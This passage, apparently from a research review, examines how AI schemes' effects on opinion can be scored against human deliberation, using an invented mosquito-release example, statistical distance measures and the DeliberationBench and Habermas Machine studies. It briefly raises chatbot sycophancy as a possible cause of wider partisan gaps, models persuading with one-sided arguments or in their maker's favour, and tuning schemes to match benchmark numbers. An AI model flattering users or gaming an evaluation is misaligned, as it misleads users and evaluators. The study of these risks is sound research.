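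These juries were well short of ideal. They had no experts to question and little time, and each had to agree on a sum of money with no natural upper limit. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a mosquito assembly would choose consistently between trial, refusal and release. It is better evidence about questions that require an assembly to pick a number, such as how much compensation to offer a neighbouring country. Giving every assembly the same point of reference, such as the yearly income of the fishermen affected, might reduce the variation.

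### Like-minded groups

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens met in groups to discuss affirmative action, global warming and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

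Sunstein has offered two explanations for such results. People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they compare themselves with the others and shift their own views to keep up. America in One Room was designed to weaken both effects. The two studies don't establish that mixing the groups explains their different results, because the Dallas participants also had a vetted briefing, trained moderators and a whole weekend, and the Colorado study was small.

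The Colorado groups were far from ideal because they lacked members who disagreed, and their results show that an evaluator can easily misread a distribution with two peaks. Suppose the mosquito country holds ten assemblies in lakeside districts, where malaria is common, and ten in the highlands, where it is rare. All the lakeside assemblies choose release and all the highland ones choose refusal. Each assembly's conclusion is predictable from its location, so the split comes from who took part, not from path dependence. But an evaluator who sees only the pooled results could think that any assembly might have reached either conclusion. An evaluator can distinguish the two causes by drawing each assembly from the whole country, or by comparing assemblies with similar members.

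### Parallel worlds

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested path dependence directly. They divided 4,581 people among separate "worlds" that had no contact with one another. In some worlds, participants gave their opinions on a series of issues after learning how earlier Democrats and Republicans in their world had answered. In the control condition, participants answered without knowing how anyone else had answered.

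Partisan divisions were much larger in the worlds where people could see earlier answers. Macy and colleagues found that the larger the divisions were, the harder it was to predict which party would take which side. A position that Republicans adopted and Democrats opposed in one world could have the reverse pattern of support in another, because the first few people to answer set a direction that later members of each party followed. If the divisions reflected deep differences in values, each party should have taken the same side in every world.

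The experiment found in real people the kind of path dependence that models of averaging and trust produce. It is not evidence that good deliberation would have the same problem, because the participants did not deliberate. They gave each other no reasons and saw only the parties' positions. A deliberative poll removes this particular influence by keeping ratings confidential, though people who talk together for a weekend can usually guess what the others think. The experiment does show that a large and stable-looking disagreement between two parties can be an accident, and that an evaluator who saw only one world could not tell whether it was.

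### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Long deliberations are expensive, so it would help if researchers could predict their results from shorter ones. Owain Evans and colleagues made an early attempt in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They proposed collecting many quick judgments, which people make in seconds or minutes, and fewer slow ones, then training a machine-learning system on both to predict what someone would say after thinking for longer.

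The researchers collected 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates and judged whether political statements were true. They tested several standard algorithms, but concluded that their data had serious limitations and that a proper test of the idea would require a better dataset. Their report is most useful as a description of the problem and of mistakes to avoid.

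The tasks also differ from the mosquito question because estimates and political statements have correct answers, so careful thought tends to move people in the same direction. A person's quick judgment about how much risk to impose on a neighbour may be a poor predictor of their considered judgment, because they may not yet have thought of the consideration that will matter most to them.

The voting model from America in One Room was trained on data from people who had not deliberated. It predicted most participants' votes well, but its largest errors were for moderates, whose votes the weekend of deliberation may have affected most. Adding data from people who had deliberated for a weekend might correct those errors, but it would still not show how a year of deliberation changes people, because nobody in the data had deliberated for that long.

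### What nobody has measured

Researchers would need many independent runs under good conditions to estimate a reference distribution well. In the earlier mosquito example, 70% of six-week assemblies and 40% of six-month assemblies chose a trial. Researchers would need about 42 assemblies of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level. If each assembly were as large as America in One Room, they would have to recruit about 44,000 people, half of them for six months.

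The same experiment would be affordable with smaller assemblies, since assemblies of 13 would need only about 1,100 people in total. But random groups of 13 differ a lot in membership, so more of the variation between runs would come from who was chosen. Estimating how often a country would choose a trial requires putting the same question to the same public many times. The more than 150 deliberative polls already held can't replace such an experiment if they covered different questions and different publics.

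Even with enough runs, researchers would not know whether better conditions would move opinion further in the same direction. Luskin and colleagues describe the hope that deliberation brings people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, those they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. On this view, if a weekend moves average support for a proposal from 7 to 5, ideal deliberation might move it to 3. But opinion does not have to keep moving in the same direction. Democrats in Dallas became less keen on several economic proposals, partly because of the expense and the national debt. With another month, they might have found a way to fund bonds for newborns and supported them again, or found further objections.

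Researchers could begin to test this by inviting a random half of a poll's participants back to discuss the same proposals for a second weekend. If their opinions kept moving in the same direction, it would be more reasonable to treat the first weekend as a step towards the ideal. If their opinions moved back, as support for the trial did in the invented six-month assembly, a scheme that matched the first weekend's results could be further from the ideal than one that left people's opinions unchanged.

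## How can an AI scheme be scored against the standard?

Suppose an evaluator adopts the invented six-week mosquito assembly as the standard, so the reference distribution is 70% trial, 20% refusal and 10% release. Two AI schemes each answer the question many times. Scheme A returns trial in 60% of its runs, refusal in 30% and release in 10%. Scheme B returns trial in 60%, refusal in 20% and release in 20%. Both return trial ten percentage points less often than the standard, but A returns refusal more often instead, while B returns release more often, and a release can't be undone.

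The evaluator has to compare whole distributions because the question has no known answer that would allow correct conclusions to be counted. The usual measures give different results about which scheme is closer. The formulas below are standard, but the calculations and proposed tests for the mosquito case are original.

### Three kinds of distance

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) states the usual goal, which is to make a model's distribution of answers, Q, as close as possible to the human distribution, P, by a chosen measure of distance. When scoring an AI scheme, P is the reference distribution and Q is the scheme's distribution.

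The simplest measure is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each conclusion y. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no conclusion in common. For A it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.10, and for B it is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.10. In both cases, 10% of the scheme's runs would need a different conclusion to match the reference. Total variation does not depend on which conclusions those are, so an extra refusal raises it as much as an extra release.

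Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly Q would do as a forecast of results that really follow P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

For A this is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.027. For B it is about 0.039. These values mean that the results of 100 ideal runs would typically be about 15 times as probable under the true percentages as under A's, and about 47 times as probable as under B's.

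B scores worse because raising a probability from 10% to 20% is a larger relative change than raising one from 20% to 30%, not because a release is irreversible. If the reference had instead put refusal at 10% and release at 20%, a scheme that doubled the refusals would have scored worse than one that added the same number of releases.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, note that this divergence changes if P and Q are swapped, and that it can be infinite. A scheme that returned trial in 75% of runs, refusal in 25% and release in none would be at a total variation distance of 0.10, like A and B. But its divergence would be infinite, because it never returns release, which ideal deliberators sometimes conclude. A cautious developer might want that scheme. A score can also be infinite by chance, since a scheme that returns release in 10% of its runs has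 a 12% chance of not doing so in 20 runs.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the conclusions are. It is the smallest amount of probability that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to go. For conclusions in a line, one step apart, the formula is

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F(k) is the total probability of the first k conclusions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it for survey answers because mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" is a smaller error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use it for questions with ordered answers and total variation for the rest.

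If the order is refusal, trial, release, both A and B are at a Wasserstein distance of 0.10, since each has 10% of its probability one step out of place. A scheme with 70% trial, 10% refusal and 20% release would be at 0.20, because the misplaced 10% has to move two steps. An evaluator who thinks release is much further from trial than refusal is could make the gap between trial and release five steps long, which would put B at 0.50 and leave A at 0.10.

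But the order is open to dispute. An assembly that saw the choice as mainly about money would order the options as refusal, release, trial. With equal steps in that order, A's distance from the reference is 0.20 and B's is 0.10, so B looks twice as close even though it has the extra irreversible releases.

### What a mistake would cost

An evaluator who cares about consequences can put a cost on each kind of mistake. Let L(s, y) be the loss when the scheme returns s and an ideal deliberation would have ended in y. If the two vary independently, then

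expected loss = Σ Σ Q(s) P(y) L(s, y)

where the sums run over every pair of conclusions.

Suppose a match has a loss of 0, a mistaken trial or refusal has a loss of 1, and a mistaken release has a loss of 10. Returning "trial" has an expected loss of 0.3, because 30% of ideal runs reach a different answer. The expected loss is 0.8 for refusal and 9 for release. Scheme A's expected loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.32, and B's is 2.14.

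A citizen who thinks mainly of the children who die while the country waits might reverse the losses, assigning 10 to a mistaken refusal and 1 to a mistaken release. A's expected loss would then be 2.67 and B's 1.96. The table also includes two schemes for comparison, an exact copy of the reference and one that always returns "trial".

| Scheme | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein (refusal, trial, release) | Expected loss, release costly | Expected loss, refusal costly |
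|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 2.67 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 2.14 | 1.96 |
| Always trial | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The penalty for a conclusion should depend on what the ideal deliberators would have said. Fixed penalties would be simpler, but to set them an evaluator would have to know how bad each conclusion was. An evaluator who knew that would already know the right answer and would not need the reference distribution.

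When people can't agree on the losses, total variation still gives an upper limit on the damage. One of Gibbs and Su's definitions implies that the expected losses of two schemes differ by at most the total variation distance between them, multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest losses for any conclusion. When releases carry high losses, that gap is 9 − 0.3 = 8.7, so a scheme at distance 0.10 can do at most 0.87 worse than an exact copy. B does 0.87 worse because it moves probability from the conclusion with the smallest loss to the one with the largest, while A does only 0.05 worse.

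No single score is enough, so an evaluator should publish the scheme's percentages next to the score they choose, and say in advance which conclusions it would be dangerous for the scheme to reach too often.

### How many runs it takes

So far the percentages have been exact, but a real evaluator has to estimate them. *Statistical primer*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, gives a formula for the number of runs needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

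n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two proportions. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With proportions of 10% and 20%, n is (0.990 + 0.421)² / 0.01, or about 200.

So it takes about 200 runs of A and 200 of B to show reliably that B returns "release" more often. Those runs may be cheap if both schemes consist only of software. To show that B returns "release" more often than ideal deliberators would, the evaluator also needs about 200 human runs, each with a separate group of people. Groups of 13 would require 2,600 people, and assemblies the size of America in One Room would require more than 100,000. Running the AI scheme more times reduces the number of human groups needed, but not below about 110.

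Rarer conclusions are even harder to compare. Telling a 1% chance of release from a 2% chance takes about 2,300 runs on each side, so a doubled risk of an irreversible decision could easily go unnoticed.

Small samples also make good schemes look worse than they are. If an evaluator compares 20 runs of an exact copy with 20 human runs, chance alone would produce an average total variation distance of about 0.14, which is more than the true distance of A or B. With 200 runs on each side, the average falls to about 0.05. An evaluator should therefore measure the distance between two sets of human runs before deciding that a scheme is far from the human one.

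An example from another field shows why a model's distance from humans should be compared with the distance between humans. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that people and language models gave to material from the debates. On the detailed labels, the combined models were at a total variation distance of 0.49 from the humans. When the researchers split the human labels into two sets, the sets were 0.45 apart on average, so the models were almost as close to the humans as the humans were to each other. Randomised model labels were at 0.75.

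### Comparing changes of opinion

An evaluator who uses a deliberative poll as a stand-in has to compare net opinion shifts instead of conclusions, as Hewitt and colleagues do for 65 policy proposals. The natural summary is the correlation between the shifts after the poll and the shifts after conversations with a chatbot. If h is the human shift on a proposal, m is the shift with AI, and a bar marks the average over all proposals, then

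r = Σ (h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ (h − h̄)² × Σ (m − m̄)²]

This makes good use of scarce data. The evaluator looks for a pattern across many proposals that each went through one deliberation, so nobody has to repeat a poll hundreds of times.

The weakness of r is that it can be high even when the shifts have the wrong size or direction. If people moved by 1, 2 and 3 points on three proposals, the correlation would be a perfect 1 whether a scheme moved them by 6, 12 and 18 or by −3, −2 and −1, all in the wrong direction. Wali and Tayyab (2026) avoid this in *Before You Poll with LLMs* by classifying each shift as a match (the same direction as the human shift and a similar size), an overshoot (the same direction but too large), a reversal (the opposite direction) or rigidity (hardly any change).

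In one experiment, five language models answered as participants in America in One Room, before and after reading a briefing. On questions about the opposing party, three of the models moved in the same direction as the human participants, but five to seven times as far. The comparison is not exact, since the human participants had also spent a weekend talking. Still, it shows why an evaluator should report the size and direction of the shifts as well as their correlation.

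Noise in either set of shifts weakens the correlation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the relevant formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of human shifts × reliability of AI shifts)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the measured shifts that reflects real differences between proposals. If reliability is 0.5 for the human shifts and 0.8 for the AI shifts, the measured correlation would be only about 0.63 even for a scheme that agreed perfectly with the reference. Hewitt and colleagues think their own correlations probably understate the true ones for this reason.

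An evaluator who knows the reliabilities can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of their product. But splitting a single poll's participants into two random halves and comparing their changes in opinion would overestimate reliability. Both halves heard the same experts, so any accident that affected everyone would count as a real difference between proposals. The correction would then be too small. Holding separate deliberation weekends on the same proposals would solve this.

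Errors can also raise a correlation. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that error common to both measurements adds a term to their covariance. If the citizens and the AI scheme both rely on a briefing that exaggerates the cost of monitoring, both will support the trial less, and this shared error will make them appear to agree.

### Should a scheme reproduce the spread?

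All three distances are zero only for an exact copy of the reference, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want one. If the government ran an exact copy of the mosquito reference once, it would have a 10% chance of getting the answer "release", which is advice to do something irreversible. It might get that answer only because a simulated farmer happened to speak before a simulated nurse.

The scheme that always returns "trial" is at a total variation distance of 0.30, three times as far from the reference as A or B. Yet it has the lowest expected loss in both columns of the table, lower even than the exact copy. A scheme's expected loss is the average of the losses of the conclusions it returns, weighted by how often it returns them, so some single conclusion always does at least as well as any mixture. Scoring by expected loss therefore never rewards a scheme for its spread, whereas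 scoring by a distance always does.

Researchers who study language models often treat a lack of variety in their answers as a fault. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) warns that a model may match the human average while its answers vary far too little, and describes this as overconfidence. The criticism is fair when a model is supposed to represent a population, because people differ and a model that attributes the average view to everyone misrepresents them. The reference distribution instead describes how the conclusions of whole deliberations vary, and some of that variation may be accidental.

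A scheme that removes the spread has probably improved on the deliberation if the spread comes from accidents such as the speaking order, but it conceals a serious disagreement if the spread comes from values on which well-informed citizens differ. The damage is greater when many people rely on the same scheme. If 30 countries with the same reference distribution all consult the scheme that always returns "trial", they will all hold trials, whereas their own ideal assemblies would have produced about 21 trials, 6 refusals and 3 releases. Any mistake in the reasoning for a trial would then affect all of them, and none could learn from a neighbour that had chosen differently.

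The evaluator could test which explanation is right by bringing together members of assemblies that reached different conclusions to exchange arguments. If most of those who had chosen refusal said they had never considered the other side's arguments and switched to the trial, the spread was largely accidental. If they had already considered those arguments and still preferred refusal, the disagreement is real. Chance would also affect the joint meeting, so the evaluator would need to repeat it.

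A scheme can also make a single recommendation and report the spread alongside it. For example, it could recommend a trial and add that about 20% of ideal deliberations would end in refusal and 10% in release. The evaluator could then score the forecast by its divergence from the reference and the recommendation by its expected loss.

Returning the most common conclusion is risky when the standard is in doubt. In the invented six-month assembly, refusal is the most common conclusion and a trial has a probability of 40%. The scheme that always returns "trial" is at a distance of 0.60 from that reference. If the longer deliberation is the better standard, this scheme has removed refusal, the conclusion it should have kept, along with the random variation.

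### Answers that don't belong together

A scheme can match the reference on every question and still give combinations of answers that no sensible group would give. Suppose the assembly also decides whether to set up a fund to compensate neighbouring countries. In the reference, the 10% of runs that end in release all set up the fund, and no others do. A scheme that answers the two questions independently, with "release" in 10% of runs and "set up the fund" in 10%, has a distance of zero from the reference on each question. But nine out of ten of its releases come without the fund, which never happens in the reference. If the evaluator scores the pairs of answers instead, the total variation distance is 0.18.

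Williams and colleagues found something similar in real survey data. They compared language models with ten groups of people, such as Germans or conservatives, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They either trained a version of a model on posts from a Reddit forum for each group or told the model which group to speak for. The trained versions were generally closer to the human answers on individual questions, but they were worse at reproducing which answers rise and fall together from group to group. Their pattern had a correlation of 0.09 with the human one, compared with 0.16 for the instructed model and 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. Both methods therefore reproduced the human pattern poorly, which the scores on individual questions did not show.

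*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows that a scheme can match human answers to each question without reproducing the relationships between answers. One of its baselines draws each answer at random from the human percentages for that question, independently of the other answers. Of all the baselines, it does best on the distribution of answers and worst on the correlations between them. A scheme can also make answers too closely related. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were more closely related than those of real philosophers.

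The remedy is to score combinations, but their number grows quickly. Three options and five yes-or-no questions make 96 combinations, far too many to estimate from a few dozen assemblies. So before scoring, the evaluator has to choose the few that matter most, such as a release without compensation.

### Matching conclusions for different reasons

Even a perfect match on every combination of answers would not show that a scheme had reached those answers by deliberating. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in simulated rooms of six, three on each side of a Korean policy question, for three rounds of discussion. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. The researchers then repeated the exercise with agents that could see only their own earlier contributions. In five of the six models tested, the rooms ended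 with nearly the same balance of opinion, so the conclusions alone would not show whether the agents had persuaded each other.

Rating the quality of the discussion did not solve the problem. Jang and colleagues had other language models judge the transcripts, and rooms in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as the ordinary rooms on justification, respect and replying to others.

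An evaluator can ask about reasons directly. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses a survey in which language-model agents rate their agreement with a list of considerations and then rank the options, before and after a discussion. Citizens could fill in the same survey. The evaluator would then see if the assemblies favoured a trial mainly because it keeps options open while the scheme favoured it mainly because it looked cheap, even though both returned "trial" 70% of the time.

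The difference would matter if the facts changed. If the cost of monitoring the island tripled, the scheme might switch to refusal while the citizens still supported the trial. A stricter test is therefore to change one fact in the briefing and see whether the scheme's distribution moves as the human one does. This is better evidence than a survey of reasons, because both language models and people can give plausible reasons that had no effect on their answers. But it requires a new set of human runs for every fact changed.

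Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot may produce the same changes in opinion as a deliberative poll by different means, and they do not suggest that developers train models to score well on their benchmark. A developer who tuned a scheme until it returned 70%, 20% and 10% on the mosquito question would have taught it only those three numbers, not how to weigh risks to neighbours. The evaluator should therefore keep some questions secret until the scheme is finished. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against penalising every departure from the poll, since a chatbot might give people accurate information that the poll's briefing left out. They recommend that researchers investigate each large difference separately.

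## Does AI move people's views as human deliberation does?

DeliberationBench is probably the most direct test of this question. Hewitt and colleagues measured how people's opinions changed after they talked to a chatbot, and compared those changes with the ones in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. A different paper, *DeliberationBench: When Do More Voices Hurt?* (Kaushal and Singh, 2025), tests groups of language models that deliberate with each other. The Habermas Machine experiments, the best-known on an AI mediator, made no comparison with deliberative polls, but they show how opinions change when an AI system writes a group's common statement.

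### The experiment

Hewitt and colleagues took their human data from four polls by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using only the American participants.

| Poll | Participants | Subjects | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Voting rules | 8 |
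| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | AI chatbots | 36 |

The proposals range from a wealth tax to letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019. But opinion in Dallas moved furthest on immigration, so the benchmark lacks some of the cases in which deliberation had its largest effects.

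The 4,088 participants in the chatbot experiment came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, chatted with an AI model and then rated the proposals again. A random three quarters discussed their topic, while the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The six models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout.

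In the policy discussions, the models were not told to persuade. Their only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, and participants were encouraged to use the chatbot to explore their own views. The experiment therefore tests roughly how the models influence people by default. The conversations averaged 10 minutes and 6.6 messages from the participant, whereas the Dallas poll lasted a long weekend.

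### Average opinions moved in similar directions

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On the 0-to-10 scale, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction and include some noise, since people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time.

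The main test uses net opinion shifts, in which opposite movements cancel out. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after a chatbot conversation. This association was statistically significant for both the US policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues also found significant correlations within groups defined by political party or initial opinion.

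The control group showed no significant association for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This counts against the idea that just chatting with an AI or seeing the questions twice would have moved people's answers in the same way. That was a particular concern for the chatbot proposals, because using a chatbot might itself change what someone thinks about chatbots.

However, the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with 255 in the group that discussed policy. Its average shifts were therefore noisier, which would make a real association harder to detect. Directly testing whether the two groups' associations differ would be more convincing than finding a significant association in one group but not the other.

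A small p-value also doesn't mean that the shifts matched closely. In the simplest version of the test, which treats every proposal as independent, a correlation of about 0.43 would be enough to produce p-values like these, but would leave more than four fifths of the variation in the polls' shifts unexplained. Noise may have weakened the measured correlation, but we can't work out by how much from significance alone.

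It is still striking that ten minutes with a chatbot moved average opinion in a direction at all similar to that of a weekend of deliberation. Perhaps a chatbot, like a good briefing, gives people the main arguments they have not yet heard. A less comforting possibility is that the chatbots and the briefing writers relied on the same experts, and so could share those experts' mistakes.

### The parties did not move closer together

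Disagreement fell in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02). After the conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the conversations it rose by 0.11 on the US policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals.

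An average shift can hide this difference. Suppose half the citizens of the mosquito country rate release at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 7. After a deliberative poll, the opponents move to 5 and the supporters stay at 7. After talking to a chatbot, the opponents stay at 3 and the supporters move to 9. Average support rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but the gap between the two camps shrinks from 4 points to 2 after the poll and grows to 6 after the chatbot.

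Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, may be responsible, though their analysis does not confirm it. A simpler possibility is that people who talk to a chatbot never meet an opponent, whereas the participants in Dallas spent a whole weekend with members of the other party.

The result on spread is less certain than the one on parties. The increase after the conversations was statistically significant on its own (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). So some of the increase may have come from answering the questionnaire twice.

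Deliberation also doesn't always reduce the spread of opinions. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin and colleagues, examines 21 deliberative polls and finds no strong or regular tendency for opinions within small groups to converge. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines two large online polls, including the 2023 forum on chatbots, and compares people who deliberated with people who only answered the surveys. Opinions consistently converged in the survey-only groups, but among people who deliberated they converged on some issues and diverged on others. A chatbot that increases the spread on one issue might therefore be having the same effect that deliberation would have had.

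*Beyond Polarization* also proposes a measure that could help test for sycophancy. It ranks participants from the strongest opponent of a proposal to the strongest supporter, before and after deliberation, and calculates how much the order changed. People who deliberated changed places more than the survey-only group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. A chatbot that mostly confirmed what each user already thought would leave the order largely intact, even if it pushed people further apart. Researchers could apply the same measure to the chatbot conversations.

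### Each topic had only one poll

DeliberationBench compares average changes in opinion, not distributions of conclusions. Each of its 12 topics comes from a single poll, so the data can't show how often another gathering would have ended differently. The 65 proposals also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because all 36 chatbot proposals come from one forum. An unusually persuasive expert there could have influenced more than half of the benchmark's reference values.

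In their article for Cosmos Institute, the researchers acknowledge that they assume another random sample of the public would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way. Partly for this reason, they do not claim that a correlation of 1 would be the best result, but they do regard a correlation of zero, and especially a negative one, as a cause for concern. This is a sensible use of the benchmark, since detecting a problem requires less precise reference data than ranking good models.

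AI and human deliberation can also shift views in the same direction but lead to different conclusions. Suppose a country adopts a proposal if its average rating is above 5, and the average starts at 4.5. If a deliberative poll raises it to 5.5 and a chatbot raises it to 4.8, only the poll leads to adoption.

Hewitt and colleagues state several other limits. All the data come from the United States, and deliberative polling has its roots in Western liberal democracy, so people in other traditions may not accept it as the standard. Polls also go out of date, and they expect many of their proposals, especially those about AI, to need new ones soon. They describe their results for the six models as a snapshot.

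A model could also move people in the right direction with bad arguments, or by presenting only one side. The researchers therefore want other tests alongside theirs, such as whether conversations leave people with more true beliefs. They would be especially concerned about differences from the polls that benefit the company that made the model. The chatbot proposals are a good place to look for these, because some ask how much personal data the companies' own products should use.

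### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

A chatbot in a private conversation has only one person's opinion to respond to. A mediator has to take account of a whole group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. They built it from two further-trained versions of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. A group spent about 15 minutes on each question:

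1. Each participant had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. The machine drafted many group statements and picked the winners by predicted rankings, in a simulated election whose rules stop near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
3. The participants rated and ranked the statements they received, and an actual ranked-choice count chose one.
4. Each participant criticised that statement in private. The machine wrote revised statements, and the participants ranked these too.
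5. The participants chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

The simulated election seems to matter more than skilful writing. Tessler and colleagues report in their 2026 essay that, when the team removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the election did most to produce statements that groups endorsed. The criticisms also helped. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To check that they weren't just favouring the latest version, the researchers asked another set of groups to compare revisions generated with and without the criticisms, and these groups preferred the revisions that used them.

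To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

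People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group of five that divides four to one has a gap of 60 percentage points. The gap grew by about 8 points on average, as if one person in every fifth group had joined the majority. In the first set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When other participants only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

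This convergence may have little to do with AI. Opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, although that finding comes from an exploratory analysis. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the method they borrowed from human mediation, in which a mediator consults each person privately and then proposes something all of them might accept.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

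One of the experiments resembles repeated runs of the same deliberation. In April and May 2023, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK met online for three weekly one-hour sessions. They worked in small groups with the Habermas Machine, and every group discussed the same nine questions. There were about 40 groups, if each had the usual five members. The groups shared no expert sessions, so they were more independent of each other than the small groups in Dallas.

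On five of the nine questions, the researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

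The evidence for the last three is weaker, and opinion on Brexit did not change at all.

On asylum and national pride, support rose from under half to over half, so a majority vote of the whole assembly would have changed its conclusion. Small groups would have reached much more varied conclusions. If members joined groups at random and each group decided by majority, about 30% of groups would favour easier asylum when 39% of members supported it, and about 52% would when 51% did. Minimum-wage supporters, at 85% of members, would win in about 97% of groups. The true percentages could differ, because members of a group influence each other. Even so, such data come much closer to a distribution of conclusions than the results of a single poll do.

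Tessler and colleagues tested whether bias in the machine could explain why the groups' views moved in the same direction. They found no significant relationship between how often a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many of its members moved towards it (p = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but the test depends on differences between groups. If the machine tilted every group's statements slightly in the same direction, the test would have few differences to detect, and the groups would seem to have reached the same view independently.

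An evaluator still could not score the machine against the reference distribution, because no comparable groups deliberated on the nine questions under better conditions. A deliberative poll on the same questions would provide a first comparison, like the one Hewitt and colleagues made for chatbots.

### Why beating a human mediator is not enough

The comparison with human mediators measures whose statements people prefer. The machine's were preferred 56% to 44%, but the human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. The result does not show how the machine would do against an experienced mediator who could also revise.

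Even if people had preferred the machine's statements by a much wider margin, that would not show that it moved their views as ideal deliberation would. Its makers trained it to write statements that people endorse, and what people endorse depends on what they believe at the time. Suppose five citizens of the mosquito country all think that a mosquito bite could alter their genes, a mistake that an entomologist could quickly correct. The machine might write an excellent statement of their shared opposition to releasing the mosquitoes, and all five might prefer it to a clumsy human version while still holding the false belief.

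Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions. The virtual assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually have. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants and is meant for people who are already informed. Tessler and colleagues agree that it should be only one part of a longer process.

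People may also endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if it reaches no conclusion. Tessler and colleagues consider this a legitimate form of common ground, which in their 2026 essay means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply. Five citizens could all endorse "Some of us would risk a release, and others want a trial first" without getting any closer to a decision.

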